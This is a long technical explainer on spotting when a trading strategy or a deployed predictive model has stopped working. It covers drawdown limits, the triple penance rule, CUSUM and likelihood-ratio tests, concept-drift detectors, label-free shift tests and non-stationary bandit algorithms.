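A drawdown beyond the limit can mean bad luck, an overestimated Sharpe ratio, or a bell-curve model that understates the risk. Rej and colleagues suggest lowering the estimated Sharpe ratio until the observed drawdown lies exactly on the 5% limit. A drawdown of 2 volatilities would lower the ratio to 0.75. The lowered ratio is better understood as the highest one still compatible with the drawdown than as a best estimate, and the true ratio could be much lower.

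She can learn more from a drawdown's depth and length together than from either alone. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, a drawdown of 0.95 volatilities is at the 5% limit, and Rej and colleagues calculate that one this deep is very unlikely to last less than about two months. If the strategy lost that much in a week, she would have reason to doubt the model of returns, whatever she thought of the edge.

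The 5% applies to a single date, chosen without looking at the results. An investor who checks every day and acts on the first breach will have false alarms much more often. By the formula for drawdown limits, a healthy rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1 first reaches a drawdown of 1.5 volatilities after only eight years on average. Landolfi puts the median worst drawdown over five years at 1.37 volatilities, so a typical healthy strategy comes close to the limit in that time. An investor using this limit would detect a complete loss of the edge in about 2.3 years. Accepting more false alarms for faster detection may be sensible if switching is cheap, but the investor should be aware of the tradeoff.

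### The triple penance rule

Bailey and López de Prado asked how much a firm should let a manager lose before stopping her, and how long it should then wait for her to recover. Suppose she earns μ a year on average with a volatility of σ. After t years, her total gain has a 5% chance of being below μt − 1.645σ√t. This level falls at first and later rises, because the scatter initially grows faster than the expected gain but eventually grows more slowly.

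*A set of functions for Triple Penance Rule*, which puts the formulas into code, gives the level's lowest point as a loss of (zσ)²/4μ at time (zσ/2μ)², where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance. The level returns to zero at time (zσ/μ)², four times as long after the start. The recovery therefore takes three times as long as the fall, whatever the Sharpe ratio or the chance the firm chooses. With a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%, the 5% level falls to a loss of 6.8% after eight months and returns to zero after 2.7 years.

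The curve joins the 5% outcomes at different dates. No single manager has to follow it, so it is not a forecast for one who has just lost 6.8%. If she still has her skill, she earns 10% a year on average from then on, so her average recovery takes about eight months, as long as the fall did. The factor of three describes how long an unlucky manager can stay below her starting point.

The loss limit has the same weakness as a 5% drawdown limit. At any one date, at most 5% of managers with a Sharpe ratio of 1 are below −6.8%. But such a manager has a probability of e^(−z²/2), or 26%, of reaching that level at some point. A firm that monitors continuously and dismisses everyone who reaches the limit will therefore lose about a quarter of its good managers, even if their returns fit the model perfectly.

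### When returns don't fit the model

Returns often have positive serial correlation, meaning good months tend to follow good months and bad months follow bad ones. This happens, for example, when a fund holds assets that rarely trade and has to estimate their prices. Bailey and López de Prado found that ignoring serial correlation can understate the potential losses of hedge fund strategies by as much as 70%.

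Serial correlation also changes the triple penance rule. The investment-education body CAIA, summarizing a working version of the paper, reports that in hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013 the recovery took as little as 1.6 times as long as the fall. CAIA concludes that good managers can get back to their previous high in a tolerable time. But the wait can still be long, because the fall itself lasts longer. If the monthly returns of a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 have a correlation of 0.3 with those of the month before, the 5% level falls for about 16 months instead of eight and returns to zero after about five years instead of 2.7. Deeper and longer losses are normal for such a fund, which is the argument for being patient with it.

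Positive serial correlation also makes a CUSUM give false alarms sooner than calculated. With a threshold of 3, the average time to a false alarm falls from 32 years to about 20 if the correlation is only 0.1, and to nine if it is 0.3. She can correct much of this by estimating the correlation and using the larger long-run volatility it implies, though a short record may not be enough to estimate it well.

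The shape of a strategy's returns also affects its drawdowns and recoveries. Landolfi simulated several styles of strategy with the same Sharpe ratio and volatility over three years. One style usually makes small gains but occasionally suffers a large loss, as a seller of insurance against market crashes does. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, the drawdown that one in ten of these strategies exceeds is 32% deeper than it would be if returns followed a bell curve, although their longest recoveries are somewhat shorter. Trend-following strategies, which often lose small amounts and sometimes gain a lot, have drawdowns about as deep as under a bell curve, but their recoveries are about 8% longer.

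In the published thresholds, the gap between drawdowns for the crash-insurance style and those under a bell curve is wider at high Sharpe ratios. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the one-in-ten drawdown is 2.88 volatilities, against 2.45 under a bell curve, but at a Sharpe ratio of 2 it is 2.21 against 1.28. This contradicts Landolfi's claim that the differences between styles are greatest at low Sharpe ratios. An investor who sets a tight limit because such a strategy has an excellent record may therefore make the biggest mistake, since the record may not contain a crash yet.

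Uncertainty about the original Sharpe ratio had a broader effect than any of the styles. When Landolfi varied the true ratio to reflect the uncertainty of an estimate from three years of data, the one-in-ten worst loss below the starting point rose by 48%, and the longest recovery by 30%. Many losses may look abnormal only because the investor never knew the ratio very precisely.

The largest effects in these simulations came from long memory, in which returns stay slightly correlated over years. At the most persistent setting, the one-in-ten drawdown was eight times as deep as in the standard model. But nearly all of that increase came from how Landolfi measured volatility. When returns are persistent, the spread of results grows faster than the square root of time, so daily volatility badly understates the volatility of a three-year result. When Landolfi held three-year volatility constant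 instead, persistence made drawdowns shallower, at about a third of the standard depth. An investor who suspects persistence should look at how much the strategy's results vary over years, not days.

### When the size of the drop is unknown

The CUSUM in these examples is designed to detect a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0, but she will rarely know in advance how far the ratio will fall. If it settles at 0.6, the total still drifts slowly downward, and the alarm takes about 11 years on average.

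A generalized likelihood ratio test handles this by trying every possible drop size and starting date and keeping the combination that best explains the data. If returns follow a bell curve, she doesn't have to try the sizes one by one. When the rule's returns averaged a per year over the last s years, in units of annual volatility, the best-fitting new Sharpe ratio is a, and the score for that period is s(1 − a)²/2. She calculates this score for every s where a is below 1 and takes the largest.

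Two flat years score 1, the same as in the CUSUM. Two years that each lose 10% score 4 instead of 3, and four years at an average of 6% score 0.32 instead of zero. The test therefore responds faster to a severe drop and can also detect a mild one. When false alarms are rare, it detects a drop about as quickly as a CUSUM designed for the drop's true size. But it can fit random variation in more ways, so it needs a higher threshold for the same rate of false alarms. It also takes more computation, because a single running total is no longer enough.

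Very short periods can cause false alarms in the generalized test. Suppose her rule loses 3% in one day, nearly five times its usual daily volatility. This adds 0.3 to the CUSUM but gives a score of more than 11 in the generalized test, because the Sharpe ratio that best fits that one day is absurdly negative. Real returns have such days more often than a bell curve would predict. She can avoid most of these false alarms by ignoring periods shorter than, say, six months, or by ruling out new Sharpe ratios below some plausible minimum.

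A Bayesian method gives her probabilities instead of a single best explanation. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, showed how to update the probability of every possible run length (the time since the last change point) after each observation. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) writes the update as a product of three terms: the previous probability of a run length, the likelihood of the new observation given that run, and the chance of a switch.

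Suppose the investor updates once a month. For each possible run length, she works out how probable the latest return was, using only the returns since that run began, and multiplies this by the run length's previous probability. She then moves most of the result to a run length one month longer and the rest to a run length of zero. The share that goes to zero is the hazard, the assumed chance of a change that month. Finally, she rescales the numbers to add up to one. To save computation, Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose probability is very small.

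She might find, for example, a 70% probability that something changed within the last two years. The change could have raised her rule's Sharpe ratio, since Adams and MacKay treat the process before and after a change as independent, so she can't read the 70% as the probability that the rule has lost its edge. For her decision she needs the probabilities of different current Sharpe ratios, which the same calculation can supply. These depend on her assumptions about how often rules change and what they change to, and when returns are noisy, those assumptions can affect the results for years. The method also doesn't fix a false alarm rate, so she has to simulate returns from a rule that still works to find out how often a given cutoff would raise a false alarm.

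If she doesn't trust the bell curve, she can use the alarms that Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo developed in *E-detectors* (2022), which limit false alarms without assuming a particular shape for the data. She starts with an imaginary dollar and bets each month against the claim that her rule still earns at least 0.83% a month on average. Each bet multiplies her money by 1 + 10 × (0.83% − the month's return). A 2% loss turns her dollar into $1.28, and a 2% gain turns it into $0.88.

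If the claim is true, she breaks even or loses on average, so the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. This figure holds no matter how often she checks or how long she continues, unlike the 5% in a drawdown limit. To detect a change at an unknown date, she starts a new one-dollar series every month and adds up the money in all of them. While the rule still works, the total grows by no more than a dollar a month on average. If she waits for the total to reach $384 before she acts, a false alarm will take at least 384 months, or 32 years, on average.

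To allow for drops of different sizes, she can run several series with larger and smaller bets and average them. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that this average is still an e-detector, so the limit on false alarms holds. Shin and colleagues also derive upper limits on the average delay and show that well-known methods based on specific distributions are special cases of theirs.

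Her bets detect the drop almost as quickly as the CUSUM in this example. If returns do follow a bell curve and the edge disappears, her money in one series grows by about 3.9% in a typical month, against 4.2% for the likelihood ratio in the CUSUM. She still has to assume a limit on gains. She can't bet more than she has, so this series of bets works only if the rule never gains more than 10.8% in a month. Without some limit, no test of a strategy's returns can rule out a high average, because the strategy might one day make a gain large enough to outweigh any number of losing months. The claim must also hold every month regardless of what happened before, and serial correlation can violate that condition even in a healthy strategy.

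### Gradual decline

All these calculations are easiest when the edge disappears overnight, but it may shrink over several years if competitors slowly copy the strategy. Suppose the Sharpe ratio of the investor's rule falls steadily from 1 to 0 over eight years.

Her CUSUM total keeps drifting downward for the first four years, because the rule still earns more than the halfway point of 5% a year. After that, the total rises on average, but slowly at first. A drawdown limit does worse, because the rule still makes money on average until the end of the eight years. Even then, the drawdown grows only through random variation unless the rule starts to lose money. A fixed-length test averages the good years with the bad, so if the whole decline happens during a 6.2-year test, she detects it only about a third of the time.

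The generalized likelihood ratio test can find a smaller drop, but its usual form treats the decline as a single step. Even with noise-free data, fitting a step at the end of the eight years would lead her to date the start of the decline 2.7 years too late and estimate the new Sharpe ratio at 0.33 when the true one had reached zero. She could fit a slope instead, but she would then have to estimate another number from noisy data.

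*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) states that the Bayesian method assumes the observations between two change points are independent and come from the same distribution. A steady decline violates this assumption because no two months have the same distribution. The method may then report several small changes, or it may treat the whole decline as one long run, so that its estimate of the current Sharpe ratio lags behind the true value. A model in which the ratio changes a little every month would suit this case better.

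When an edge declines gradually, e-detectors keep their limit on false alarms, because the limit applies only while the rule is healthy. But they become slower, because bets sized for a complete loss of the edge lose money while most of it remains. The investor must also decide what she means by healthy. If she bets against a Sharpe ratio of at least 1, an alarm is correct as soon as the ratio falls to 0.99, though she might be happy to continue at 0.7. If she bets against a ratio of at least 0.5 instead, she will get fewer alarms about harmless changes but take much longer to detect a complete failure, because the difference she has to detect is half as large.

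Competition can delay detection further, because imitators' buying produces a one-off gain that tends to keep her drawdown and CUSUM total near zero. Evidence against the rule may not start to build up until the buying stops.

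## Detecting a change in what a model has to predict

The owner of a trading rule has one stream of results to watch, while the owner of a predictive model can watch both the inputs it receives and, once she learns the correct answers, its errors. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Let X be an input, here the details on an application form, and Y the correct answer, called the label. P(X) describes how common each kind of application is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each kind of applicant is to repay. Together they determine the distribution of the data, because P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X).

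Researchers call a change in P(X) alone virtual drift or covariate shift, and a change in P(Y|X) real concept drift. In label shift, how common each answer is changes, but the inputs that go with each answer do not. For example, an epidemic can make a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Each kind of change can happen abruptly, gradually or repeatedly.

### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

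Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example of a harmless shift. They scatter points evenly over a square with sides of length 1 and label each point by whether it lies more than half a unit from one corner. Then they draw new points concentrated near that corner, which raises the share within half a unit of it from about 20% to 48%. A monitor of the inputs would raise an alarm. But the curve dividing the two labels has not moved, so a model that learned it accurately still gives the right answers, apart from a little random noise in the labels.

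Suppose a model uses the hour of the day to predict whether electricity will be cheap or expensive, and its owner asks for one prediction every hour. The model is always right until the supplier swaps its day and night rates. The inputs are still the same 24 hours, but every correct answer has flipped, so all the model's predictions are now wrong.

A monitor that sees only inputs could not detect this, however much data it had, because the inputs have the same distribution before and after the swap, and any alarm it raised would be a coincidence. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a benchmark in which detectors without labels found changes in P(Y|X) only when the inputs changed too. Any test result from before such a change, including a certificate that an AI guardrail works, describes a rule that no longer applies.

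### Two detectors that count errors

If the correct answers arrive promptly, the model's owner can monitor its error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, tracks p, the share of the model's predictions that have been wrong since its last reset. After i predictions, the standard error of that share is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM records p and s when their sum is lowest. It raises an alarm when the current p + s exceeds the recorded p plus three times the recorded s.

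Suppose the lowest point comes after 1,000 cases, with an error rate of 10%. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095, so the alarm level is 0.10 + 3 × 0.0095, or about 12.85%. The warning level is two standard errors above the lowest error rate, or 11.9%. When p + s reaches the warning level, the system starts saving new cases, and if the alarm follows, it trains a replacement model on them.

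If the true error rate jumps to 20% right after the thousandth case, DDM typically raises the alarm about 240 cases later. If the jump comes after 10,000 cases, the alarm takes about 640. It takes longer even though the alarm level is lower, at 10.9%, because the long record of mostly correct predictions dilutes the new errors, as it would in a CUSUM that never reset to zero.

One remedy is to compare only a window of recent results. The user then has to choose the window's size, and according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), large windows may miss rapid drift while small ones may miss gradual change. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a method that adjusts the size automatically.

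ADWIN stores each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0. It splits the stored results, called the window, into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the two averages each time. If the averages at any split differ by more than a set limit, ADWIN drops the oldest results and tests again, until no split exceeds the limit. The window therefore grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change.

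In its simplest form, the limit for parts of n₀ and n₁ results, with n in total, is

limit = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2 )

where δ caps the chance of a false alarm at each step. With δ = 0.002 and 2,000 results, two equal halves must differ by about 12 percentage points. The newest 100 results must differ from the other 1,900 by about 28 points. ADWIN can thus react quickly to a large jump but needs more data for a small one. With 1,000 old results and 1,000 new ones, it would still miss a rise from 10% to 20%, which DDM usually catches within a few hundred cases. Practical versions use a somewhat tighter limit. In return for the slower response, Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes, which DDM lacks.

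### When the model corrects itself

Error-based detectors can miss a change if the model adapts to it quickly. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Blind Spot Paradox* with an adaptive random forest, a group of ten decision trees that vote on each answer. The trees learn from every new case, and the forest replaces a tree when its internal ADWIN detector signals drift. Outside the forest, a CUSUM detector added up errors above the usual rate.

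If a change raises the error rate by 50 percentage points, this CUSUM grows by about 0.49 per case, after subtracting a small allowance for noise, so it takes about 51 cases to reach a threshold of 25. If the forest recovers sooner, the total drifts back down and may never trigger the alarm.

With that threshold, the CUSUM missed every change that raised the error rate by less than 11 points, because the signal was too weak. It missed 8% of changes of about 33 points, but 96% of those at 50 points, because the forest adapted faster to bigger changes. A threshold of 50 caught fewer than 1% of changes of any size. A threshold of 8 reliably caught changes above 15 points, but it produced far too many false alarms once the data contained noise.

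Minato and colleagues then replayed the same streams with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the drop in error, and the first replacement of a tree for only 0.71%. Yet for a 33-point change and a threshold of 50, blocking all replacements raised the number of detections from 0 to 49 in 100 runs, because the total peaked so close to the threshold that a small difference could decide whether there was an alarm.

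A missed alarm does little harm if the model's owner only wants accurate predictions. But a bank may also need to know that a new kind of fraud has appeared. The bank could run a frozen copy of the model alongside the live one, since the copy would keep making the errors that the live model has learned to avoid.

### Late and missing answers

A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns what a rejected applicant would have done. In card fraud detection, a bank may use a model's predictions for months before it learns which transactions were fraudulent.

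In *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026) tested how well 16 detector configurations work when labels are missing or late. They generated seven kinds of artificial stream, each with 100,000 cases and changes at cases 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000. Some changes were abrupt and others took 500 cases. In one experiment they removed up to 99% of the labels, and in another they delayed every label by up to 10,000 cases. They ran each configuration 30 times.

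Delay alone left some detectors accurate but slow. With abrupt changes and the longest delay, DDM found all four changes on three of the streams and typically raised no false alarms there. Its alarms came 10,070 to 10,300 cases after the change, which was within about 300 cases of receiving the first relevant labels. It did worse on other streams, and on one it usually found no changes. The model also keeps making bad predictions while its owner waits for an alarm. In a separate demonstration with ADWIN, delayed labels cut a model's average accuracy from 81% to 66%.

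Missing labels impaired detection more. With 99% of them gone, DDM still found all four changes on two streams, but it raised more than 370 alarms in a typical run. On three other streams it usually found none of the changes. A detector based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two small samples, found every change on every stream, but it raised between 1,760 and 3,100 alarms per run. That is one alarm every 30 to 60 cases, so it would have appeared to detect a change on any date, whether or not one had occurred.

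These alarm counts are hard to interpret. Only about 1,000 labels remained in each stream, and DDM waits for at least 30 cases after a reset, so it should raise no more than about 33 separate alarms. The software may have counted one alarm again at each unlabelled case that followed. Such repeat counting would not explain the low detection rates on some streams or the failure of STUDD, a method designed for missing labels. STUDD trains a second model to imitate the first and checks for disagreement between them, but it usually found no changes when 99% of labels were missing. Alencar and colleagues did not test detectors based on deep learning, and they consider the problem largely unsolved.

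### Confidence and estimated errors

A model's confidence can change before its error rate does. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 95% before a change and 55% after it. The model is still right, so DDM and ADWIN detect no change. In *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) monitor one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In the example, this rises from 0.05 to 0.45.

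Lu and colleagues' detector, PUDD, tries every way of splitting the recent data into an older and a newer part. For each split, it sorts the values into bins and uses a chi-square test to check whether the proportions in the bins differ between the two parts. They prove that these proportions change whenever the error rate does, and can also change while the error rate stays constant. The measure can therefore reveal changes that an error count misses, but it still requires the correct answer for each case.

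In tests against seven older detectors, using models that kept learning, PUDD gave the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and model. On electricity price data, a neural network reached 74.9% with PUDD and 72.3% with the best older detector. But Lu and colleagues entered PUDD with three different thresholds, which gave it three chances to win each comparison. They also measured accuracy after retraining, which a detector can improve without finding real changes, just by triggering retraining more often.

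Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for model owners who want to hear only about harmful changes. It uses labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper limit on the model's original error rate. During deployment, it keeps updating a lower limit on the average error rate so far. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the owner chooses, such as five percentage points. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of the test ever raising an alarm stays below a preset level, such as 5%, however often the owner checks. The test can also use labels that arrive late, in batches.

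Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted this test for cases with no labels after deployment. They trained a second model to estimate the first one's errors, used labelled data to choose a cutoff that separated likely large errors from small ones, and tracked the share of new cases whose estimated error was above the cutoff. The second model typically explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but it only had to rank cases roughly. Across artificial shifts in four datasets, the test detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that tracked the average estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

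Real changes were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate model for each American state on 2014 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They applied each model to the other states and to data from 2014 to 2018. The test detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial.

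The guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases with small errors don't start to exceed the cutoff more often than before. It doesn't guarantee that the test will detect harm. If the electricity supplier swaps its rates, the second model receives the same hours as before and estimates the same errors, so the test raises no alarm even though every prediction is wrong. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) proposes another label-free method, based on the control charts that factories use, but it has the same limit. An owner who can't label everything could instead pay to check a small random sample, and even 20 predictions would be enough to reveal the swap.

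### Does the answer depend on the window?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that drift detection is an ill-posed problem, meaning one with no well-defined answer. They consider a quantity whose average rises in steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time units. A detector that compares the first half with the second finds a difference of about 5, half the true difference between start and end. Moving the split towards either end makes the estimate for that end more accurate and the estimate for the other less accurate. Choosing the right split would require already knowing how the data changed.

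They add that people with real data rarely know when changes happened, so they can't check whether an alarm was correct. Better predictions after an alarm don't show that it was correct, because retraining on recent data often helps even when nothing has changed.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the practical value of drift detectors by comparing them with plain retraining on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and measurements of insects. An adaptive random forest, which uses drift detectors, had the best median rank, at 2. A forest retrained at regular intervals on all past data came close, at 3. Simpler models with drift detectors ranked no better than 9. But the adaptive forest could update after every case. When it had to wait for its labels as long as the retrained forest did, the retrained forest was more accurate on 8 of the 11 streams.

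The argument about windows proves less than the paper's title suggests. If nothing changes, both parts of the window come from the same distribution wherever the split falls. They differ only by chance, and a test can limit how often chance differences cause an alarm. An alarm is therefore evidence that something changed, even if it gives little information about when or how much. This reasoning assumes that cases are independent. Many real streams have runs of similar cases, which can cause alarms when the long-run pattern is stable.

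What counts as a change also depends on the owner's purpose. Comparing July with September shows a shift in traffic that comparing two Septembers does not, and both results are correct. The owner can avoid this ambiguity by asking a narrower question with a definite answer that labels can supply, such as whether the average error rate since deployment is more than five points above the rate in testing.

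The experiment is good evidence against using detectors only to schedule retraining when labels are plentiful and retraining is cheap. It doesn't cover cases where a system's owner must pay for each label or decide whether to switch the system off. Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a point in detection, but they want researchers to study where and how data change, not only whether they do.

### Opponents who adapt

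Fraudsters, spammers and malware writers change their methods because a detector catches them. If a bank's model blocks large transfers to new accounts, thieves can send several small ones. Competitors similarly make a trading rule less profitable over time, but they do it by pursuing the same profits rather than by looking for a model's mistakes.

This makes the change harder to notice than ordinary drift, which may bring unfamiliar cases that lower a model's confidence. A thief who succeeds has found transactions that the model confidently accepts, so monitoring its confidence or estimated error may not reveal the change. The bank finds out when customers complain, and once it retrains the model, the thieves have a reason to change tactics again.

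Tests can hide this decline if they ignore dates. If researchers mix malware from several years and split it at random, the detector trains on some programs that are newer than those it is tested on, which is impossible in real use. Published detectors had scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues used about 129,000 Android apps from three years and found that such results were often inflated, both because detectors had trained on apps newer than the test apps and because the tests contained an unrealistic share of malware. A fair test trains the detector on older apps and measures its performance month by month on newer ones.

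Detectors that keep learning can respond faster to opponents, but they are harder to monitor from outside. In 2026, Minato and colleagues tested outside monitors on several benchmarks, including one for bank fraud. The monitors missed shifts in steady data streams, and in noisy streams they raised many false alarms when the forest model being monitored replaced its trees.

### Retraining, forgetting and reusing old models

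The usual response to drift is to retrain on recent data, and how much data to keep depends on how fast the drift is. Suppose a lender estimates its repayment rate, currently about 90%, from the last n cases, and the rate drifts by one percentage point every 1,000 cases. The cases are n/2 cases old on average, so the estimate is out of date by 0.00001 × n/2. It also has a random error of about √(0.09/n). The combined squared error is smallest when n is about 1,200. If the rate drifts ten times as fast, the best n falls to about 260.

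*The Window Dilemma* shows how much the wrong choice can reduce accuracy. On the insect stream with slow change, a forest retrained on only the latest 500 cases reached 58.4% accuracy, against 55.0% for one that used all past data. But a simpler model on the same stream fell from 46.5% to 39.2% when it was restarted from scratch every 60 cases. The forest that used all past data did better on 8 of the 11 streams. On most of them, the forest that discarded old data had only 50 cases to learn from, so small samples partly explain this result.

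A compromise is to discard old examples gradually. *Efficient data stream classification via probabilistic adaptive windows* (Bifet, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that keeps some older examples along with the latest ones, so that a model can adapt quickly without losing all information about earlier conditions.

If old conditions may return, as traffic patterns do each September, the owner can store retired models instead of deleting them. After an alarm, she tests the stored models on the newest labelled cases and brings back the best one if it beats the current model. *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams* (Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes, 2023) reviews methods for handling conditions that recur.

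Choosing among existing models takes much less data than training a new one. Suppose the current model is now wrong 30% of the time and a retired one would be wrong 10% of the time. Over 50 cases, she should expect about 15 errors from the current model and 5 from the retired one, and the retired model would make fewer errors more than 99% of the time. But if she has 200 retired models, one of them may do well on 50 cases by luck, just as the best of many worthless trading rules has an impressive backtest. She should test the best model on further cases before relying on it, and train a new one if the old conditions have not returned.

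## Finding changes that current behaviour does not reveal

The owner of a predictive model can check a sample of its predictions to see whether they are still right. But a bandit learner, like the commuter who misses the bypass, has to retry a rejected option to find out whether it has improved, and each trial earns a little less reward if the option is still worse.

### How often to try a loser

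Suppose a learner chooses between two options for 10,000 rounds. Option A gives one point with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4. At some unknown round, B's probability jumps to 0.9. A learner that has settled on A for good then misses out on an average of 0.3 points a round, or 1,500 points in total if the jump comes halfway through.

Standard bandit algorithms never abandon B completely. A well-known one, UCB1, adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is √(2 ln t/n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times UCB1 has tried that option. While nothing changes, UCB1 tries B about 310 times in the first 10,000 rounds and 60 times in the next 10,000, but only eight times between rounds 90,000 and 100,000. Trying B less often makes sense if the odds are fixed. But if B improves around round 90,000,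 UCB1 may take more than 1,000 rounds to try it once, and that wait grows in proportion to how long the algorithm has been running.

Garivier and Moulines proved in 2011 that for any algorithm whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, when nothing changes, there is some setting with a change in which its regret is at least of order T/log T, which is almost as bad as never adapting.

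The learner could instead try B in a fixed share, a, of rounds and apply a CUSUM to B's payoffs. After the jump, each trial adds about 0.55 to the total on average. With a threshold of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, the learner needs about 17 trials to detect the jump. Over 500 trials before the jump, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

Each trial of B before the jump costs 0.2 points, so exploration costs up to 0.2 × 10,000a = 2,000a. After the jump, the learner needs 17/a rounds to collect 17 trials and loses 0.3 points in nearly all of them, which comes to about 5/a. Therefore

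total loss = 2,000a + 5/a.

The best rate is a = √(5/2,000) = 5%, at which each part of the loss is 100 points and the total is 200. At a rate of 1% or 25%, the total would be 520. The calculation counts losses from exploration over all 10,000 rounds because the learner doesn't know when the jump will come.

Over T rounds, the loss from exploration is 0.2Ta, the best exploration rate is 5/√T and the total loss at that rate is 2√T. A run 100 times as long loses ten times as much, because the learner explores a tenth as often. With L such changes, the loss from late detection becomes 5L/a and the minimum total loss is 2√(LT). A longer run also needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare, which adds a logarithmic factor to the loss. Garivier and Moulines showed that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T if even one change is possible.

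The commuter can do a similar calculation. Suppose the bypass has a one in 1,000 chance of opening each day, and a single trip would reveal it. If she tries the village lane every n days, the trials add an average of 5/n minutes a day to her commute, and finding the bypass late adds 0.001 × 10 × n/2 = 0.005n minutes. The sum is smallest when n is about 32, so she should try the lane about once a month.

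### Forgetting old evidence

A learner can also explore by forgetting old results. A sliding window calculates averages and bonuses from only the last w rounds. As old trials of B drop out of the window, B's bonus rises until the learner tries B again. Discounting does this gradually by multiplying the weight of every past payoff by a factor such as 0.99 each round.

Garivier and Moulines proved that both methods have regret of order √(LT), up to logarithmic factors, if the differences between options never become very small and the user knows L in advance. For one change in 10,000 rounds, their formula gives a window of about 600 rounds.

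Counting changes works badly when payoffs drift. If B's payoff rises by 0.00005 every round, the number of changes is almost as large as T, so √(LT) is close to T, which is no better than losing a point every round. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) therefore measured total variation, V, which takes the largest change in any option's average payoff between one round and the next, and adds these up over all rounds. V is 0.5 for both a sudden jump of 0.5 and a steady rise of 0.5 over the whole run.

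Besbes and colleagues' method restarts the learner every b rounds. Learning from scratch adds about √b to the regret each time, and there are T/b restarts over T rounds, so learning adds about T/√b in total. Drift between restarts adds about Vb, where V is the total change in payoffs. The two are equal when b = (T/V)^(2/3), which gives regret of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a better order for a given V. If payoffs keep drifting at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret, which means no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per round will shrink to zero.

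The schedule depends on V, which users rarely know. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) describes the same difficulty for discounting. A second bandit algorithm can choose among several discount factors, but the resulting bound grows with T^(3/4), which is worse than optimal. Adjusting the factor in every round is hard because each adjustment has only one new payoff to go on.

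### Restarting after an alarm

A learner can keep all its evidence until a detector signals a change and then start again, rather than forgetting on a schedule. M-UCB (Cao et al., 2019) detects changes by comparing the older and newer halves of each option's most recent payoffs. It sets aside a fixed share of rounds for trying every option, so that the detector has data on all of them. To set it up, the user needs to know how many changes will occur and have some idea of the size of the smallest one.

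GLR-klUCB, by Besson and colleagues (2022), uses a generalized likelihood ratio test, so the user doesn't have to specify the size of the change. It also explores more after each restart, which removes the need to know how many changes there will be. Its guarantee still requires enough time between changes to collect evidence about each one.

Auer, Gajane and Ortner removed that condition in 2019 with AdSwitch. Their algorithm drops an option once it looks clearly worse than another, but still checks it at random times. Detecting a change of size d takes about 1/d² trials, ignoring logarithmic factors, so AdSwitch runs short checks for large changes fairly often and long checks for small changes rarely. If a check finds a change, the algorithm restarts.

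MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021, extends this idea to many kinds of learning problem. It takes almost any algorithm designed for a stationary setting and runs copies of it over periods of different lengths. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, one copy always covers the whole block, and each 64-round stretch has about a one-in-four chance of getting a fresh copy. The shortest copy scheduled for a given round makes the choice, while the longer ones pause. A fresh copy starts with no data, so it explores everything again and may find an improvement that the long-running copy would miss.

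MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests signals a change. The first checks whether a copy has earned much more than an earlier estimate of the best possible payoff, which would suggest that something has improved. The second checks whether payoffs have fallen far below the estimates, which would suggest that something has got worse.

### Counting only changes that matter

Many changes don't call for a restart. If B's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while A still pays 0.6, the learner should carry on with A. Even if B becomes better than A, the change may not matter if the difference is small or short-lived.

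Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, precisely defined when a significant shift has occurred. With K options, an option fails over a period of n rounds if always choosing it would have earned at least √(Kn) less total reward than making the best choice in each round. Learning from scratch over the same period would lose roughly as much reward. A significant shift occurs once every option has failed over some period since the last such shift.

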